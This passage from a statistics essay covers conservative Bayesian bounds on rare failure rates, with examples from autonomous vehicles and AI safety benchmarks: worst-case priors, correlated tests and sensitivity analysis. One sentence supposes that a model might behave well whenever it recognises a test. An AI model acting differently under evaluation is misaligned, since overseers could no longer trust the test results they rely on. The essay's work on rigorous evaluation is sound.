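Developers also replace their systems often. If one version has driven the required 69 million miles, the number that the next version needs depends on how confident the evaluator is that it is no worse. It needs none at 100% confidence, about 19 million at 99%, and about 170 million at 80%, which is more than twice what the first version needed. The 80% figure is so high because the evaluator has no direct belief that the new version meets the goal, and the test must overcome the doubt left by a 20% chance that it is worse. Zhao and colleagues also found that, when this confidence is below 100%, additional clean miles for the old version can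 eventually increase the number that the new one needs.

### No prior is worst for every question

The prior that gives the worst result for one claim can give an optimistic result for another. With θ = 0.5, ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 clean runs, the worst prior for the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.01 puts its unfavourable half just above 0.01. A failure rate that high makes 1,000 clean runs so unlikely that this half has almost no weight in the posterior, and the expected failure rate is 1.0 in 10,000. Moving that half to about 0.0014 raises the expected rate to 3.8 in 10,000. An evaluator who reused the first prior to forecast the number of failures in deployment would underestimate the worst case by a factor of nearly four.

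Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for another quantity, the chance that the next m runs all succeed. The evaluator divides the possible failure rates into intervals and assigns a probability to each. The worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, and a fixed-point equation gives its position. With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are also clean is at least 88%.

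### When the record leaves out the kind of failure

The guarantee also depends on how much detail the evaluator records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They compared the worst-case confidence in two cases, one where the evaluator records the type of each failure and one where the evaluator records only that a failure occurred.

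Whether the log labels each failure as a false alarm or a missed danger makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter a lot after one. Suppose the evaluator assumes only that the total failure rate isn't zero. One prior that fits this assumption allows a good monitor to raise false alarms but never to miss a danger. If the log records a missed danger, that prior rules out the good monitor, and the worst-case confidence falls permanently to zero. If the log is unlabelled, the same failure might have been a false alarm, so a finite number of further clean runs can restore the confidence.

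The evaluator therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the less informative record, even though they use the worst prior in both cases. If the evaluator assumes a minimum rate for each kind of failure, recovery is possible with labels too, but in one case it takes about 1,000 times as many further clean runs as the analysis without labels suggests. Salako and Muhammad propose that an evaluator with unlabelled failures calculate the worst case for every possible split between the two kinds and report the lowest confidence.

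### Doubts about independence

All the bounds so far assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, included doubt about this assumption in the prior. In their model, a run fails with probability x, and a run that follows a failure fails with probability λ. The runs are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, the system never leaves the state it starts in, so a test that begins with a success has no failures. The probability of seeing no failures is then 1 − x, however many runs the test has.

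Suppose the evaluator gives probability φ to positive correlation and the rest to independence, with φ no larger than 1 − θ. The worst prior gives all of φ to a system with a failure rate just above b and λ = 1. The worst-case confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n].

The table compares no doubt with a doubt of 2%, again for θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001.

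| Clean runs | Confidence if φ = 0 | Confidence if φ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 3,500 | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | Above 99.99% | 94.3% |
| 50,000 | Above 99.99% | 23% |

If there is a small doubt about whether the runs are independent, more clean runs eventually reduce confidence in the bound. If runs were independent and failed at a rate of one in 10,000, at least one of 50,000 runs would almost certainly have failed. A clean record therefore fits better with a test that can't reveal the failures. For an AI system, the prompts might all avoid the same weakness, or the model might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

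In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered a nuclear protection system that might have no faults, so ε is zero. With ε = 0, more clean runs never reduce confidence, but confidence levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ). If θ = 0.7, reaching 95% confidence requires φ to be below about 3.7%, however long the test. They also found cases where a few isolated failures support more confidence than none, because the failures show that the test can detect failures and that failures don't persist.

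### Letting the base distribution range over everything

A Dirichlet process prior requires a base distribution, and if α is small and no failures have been observed, its credible bound on the failure rate can fall close to zero. In *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability*, Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014) avoid choosing a base distribution by fixing α and including every possible one, from one that makes failure impossible to one that makes it certain.

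Before the test, the probability of failure could then be anything from 0 to 1. After n clean runs, the probability that the next run fails lies between

0 and α/(α + n).

With α = 1 and 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 1/1,001. Benavoli and colleagues get this limit without specifying how failing scores would be distributed beyond the threshold.

The worst base distribution puts all its probability on failure, so the failure rate has a Beta(α, n) posterior and its credible bound stays above zero. When α = 1, the 95% bound equals the pass/fail bound, as before. It is 0.0019 for α = 0.5 and 0.0047 for α = 2. A larger α makes the bound more conservative because it gives more weight to a base distribution that could be entirely wrong.

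The evaluator still has to choose α, because a set containing every possible prior would give bounds that never narrow. For example, it would include a prior that puts all its probability on a failure rate of 50%, which no amount of data could change. One convention is to choose the α that halves the gap between the upper and lower limits after the first observation, which gives α = 1 for a single probability.

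*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea. It models the failure probabilities within each area of use with Beta distributions, calculates the posterior for every setting in an admissible set, and reports the highest and lowest curves. These bounds depend on the chosen set, so leaving out plausible settings can make them too narrow.

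An evaluator can also use the idea to test a mixture. In the earlier example with ten near misses around 6 and failure at 8, the mixture's 95% bound was about 9 in 10,000, and components not yet seen had a 5.8% chance of producing a failing score. If we keep the observed components but assume that every unseen one always fails, the bound rises to about 33 in 10,000, slightly above the pass/fail bound. So the mixture improved on the pass/fail bound only because its base distribution made unseen components unlikely to fail.

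### Priors that can learn about rare events

Worst-case analysis protects a claim against a bad prior, but it doesn't show which priors lead to the true rate as data accumulate. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) identifies a set of priors that do, however rare the event. Their density near zero behaves like a power of the failure rate p, and they include every Beta distribution. For any margin of relative error, there is a number N such that the posterior mean after n runs is probably within that margin of the true rate whenever np is at least N. N depends on the prior but not on p, so an event that is ten times rarer needs only ten times as many runs for the same accuracy.

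The theorem can fail if the prior vanishes too quickly near zero. For example, if the prior density is proportional to exp(−1/p), the posterior after n clean runs concentrates around 1/√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 runs and 0.001 for a million. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after a million clean runs would be about 0.000001. Under the exp(−1/p) prior, lowering the estimated failure rate by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many clean runs.

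Fudenberg and colleagues also proved that the condition on np is the best possible. Since np is the expected number of failures, the theorem usually doesn't cover an evaluator who has seen none. After n trials without a failure, these priors all give a posterior mean of roughly a constant divided by n, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. A suitable prior ensures that the estimate will improve once failures appear, but it can't replace the information those failures provide.

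The second theorem covers comparisons. A physician choosing between a drug and surgery, each with rare complications, can probably avoid a badly wrong ranking once the expected number of complications passes a similar constant. The same would hold for an evaluator comparing how often two versions of a model produce the same kind of failure.

### How far one evaluation can move belief

The odds formula contains the quantity that Kaur uses to judge evaluations. Her evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses about a system's failure rate. For a benchmark and a claim of safety, a clean record reaches this ceiling. If the hypotheses are a rate p and half that rate, the factor is

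((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))^n.

The table applies this formula to four of the eight test suites in her audit and assumes independent prompts.

| Test suite | Prompts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 3.5 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 7.5 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 13.7 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 39,000 | 2.9 | 1.11 |

A clean AdvBench result is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur notes that the suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 prompts to test whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

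Detecting an improvement between two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. The suites would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

Her calculation also shows that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when p is above 0.13%, and weaker when p is lower. For very rare failures, one failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result barely changes them.

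How much a clean result must change the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds. The clean result must then change the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at p = 1% and about 92,000 at p = 0.01%.

Skilled red-teaming can reach such factors with far fewer trials. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to test their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Evaluators also need to estimate how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models, which is harder.

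### Are the worst priors too pessimistic?

The worst prior allows only two failure rates, exactly one in 10,000 and just above one in 1,000, and nobody believes that. It also changes with the claim and the data, so it can look as if someone chose it to oppose the claim after seeing the evidence. Salako and Muhammad reply that the evaluator doesn't need to hold this prior. It matters because it is consistent with everything the evaluator could defend, so the stated evidence gives no reason to exclude it.

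An evaluator who finds the result too pessimistic can add another belief and defend it. Salako and Muhammad show that, as the intervals become finer, the worst-case chance of future success approaches the value from a fully specified prior. Adding beliefs also tightens the bound on the probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000, which was 4.3% in the first example. If the evaluator is also 99% sure that the rate is at most 2 in 10,000, the bound falls to 0.4%, and being 99.9% sure that it is at most 3 in 10,000 reduces it to 0.04%. The Beta(1, 23,025) prior contains these same beliefs, but stating them separately lets readers see each one and ask what supports it.

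The complaint that the range of answers is too wide is fair when an evaluator has good evidence that is hard to express as a probability. Otherwise, the width mostly reflects how little a small test can show about rare failures. A greater weakness is that the method depends on θ, the evaluator's stated confidence. The bound is guaranteed for every prior that fits θ, but the guarantee has no value if the evaluator states 90% when the evidence supports only 60%.

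### A sensitivity report for a mixture

An evaluator who publishes a tail rate from a Dirichlet process mixture should show how it changes with four choices:

- **Kernel:** fit one thin-tailed and one heavy-tailed kernel. For scores between 0 and 1, compare Beta kernels with normal kernels on the logit scale. For losses without an upper limit, try tail indices of 1, 2 and 3.
- **Base distribution:** halve and double its spread, then assume that every unseen component fails.
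- **α:** try 0.1, 1 and 10. If the model estimates α, vary the prior on α as well.
- **Threshold:** include the failure threshold, a lower one that several scores exceed, and a more extreme one.

The next table does this for the example with 990 scores around 0 and ten around 6. It gives posterior means, with the two observed components held fixed. The standard settings are a normal kernel, α = 1 and a base distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

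| Setting changed | Tail rate at 6 | Tail rate at 8 | Tail rate at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 × 10^−3 | 2.9 × 10^−4 | 9.3 × 10^−6 |
| Student t kernel | 6.1 × 10^−3 | 6.6 × 10^−4 | 1.4 × 10^−4 |
| α = 0.1 | 5.0 × 10^−3 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 |
| α = 10 | 6.1 × 10^−3 | 8.0 × 10^−4 | 9.2 × 10^−5 |
| Base standard deviation 2.5 | 5.0 × 10^−3 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 4.2 × 10^−9 |
| Base standard deviation 10 | 5.3 × 10^−3 | 4.4 × 10^−4 | 1.2 × 10^−4 |
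| Every unseen component fails | 6.0 × 10^−3 | 1.2 × 10^−3 | 1.0 × 10^−3 |

At a threshold of 6, which about five scores exceed, the estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2, compared with a factor of 5 at 8 and about 240,000 at 12. The evaluator could reasonably publish the rate at 8 with its range, but the data provide almost no information about the rate at 12.

Changing one setting at a time can miss worse combinations. If α is 10 and every unseen component fails, the tail rate at 8 is 1%, about eight times the highest figure in that column. The report should therefore include combinations of at least the most important settings.

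Refitting a large model for every combination takes time. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to calculate, for variational fits, how quickly a result changes as α or the stick-breaking distribution changes, without refitting. The reply to commentators, *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2023), discusses measures for different quantities of interest. An evaluator should calculate the sensitivity of the tail rate itself, not just that of the density. These measures describe the effects of small changes in the prior, so an evaluator can use them to choose which settings to examine, but they can't replace full refits with very different priors.

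Alongside the table, the evaluator should publish:

- the number of runs and failures, what counts as one run, and how strongly related runs are correlated;
- the pass/fail bound from the same record;
- the highest score and the number of scores near the failure threshold;
- the 95% and 99.9% credible bounds, before and after the test, since a large gap between the two levels can reveal a collapsing prior;
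- the share of the tail rate that comes from components with no observed scores;
- the prior confidence that someone using only the passes and failures would need to reach the same bound.

Suppose that none of the 1,000 scores in the example passed 8. The mixture gives a 95% bound of 9 in 10,000 on the failure rate. To get the same bound from the clean record alone, an evaluator would need to be about 90% confident beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Readers can then judge whether ten near misses and the assumption of a normal kernel justify the same bound.
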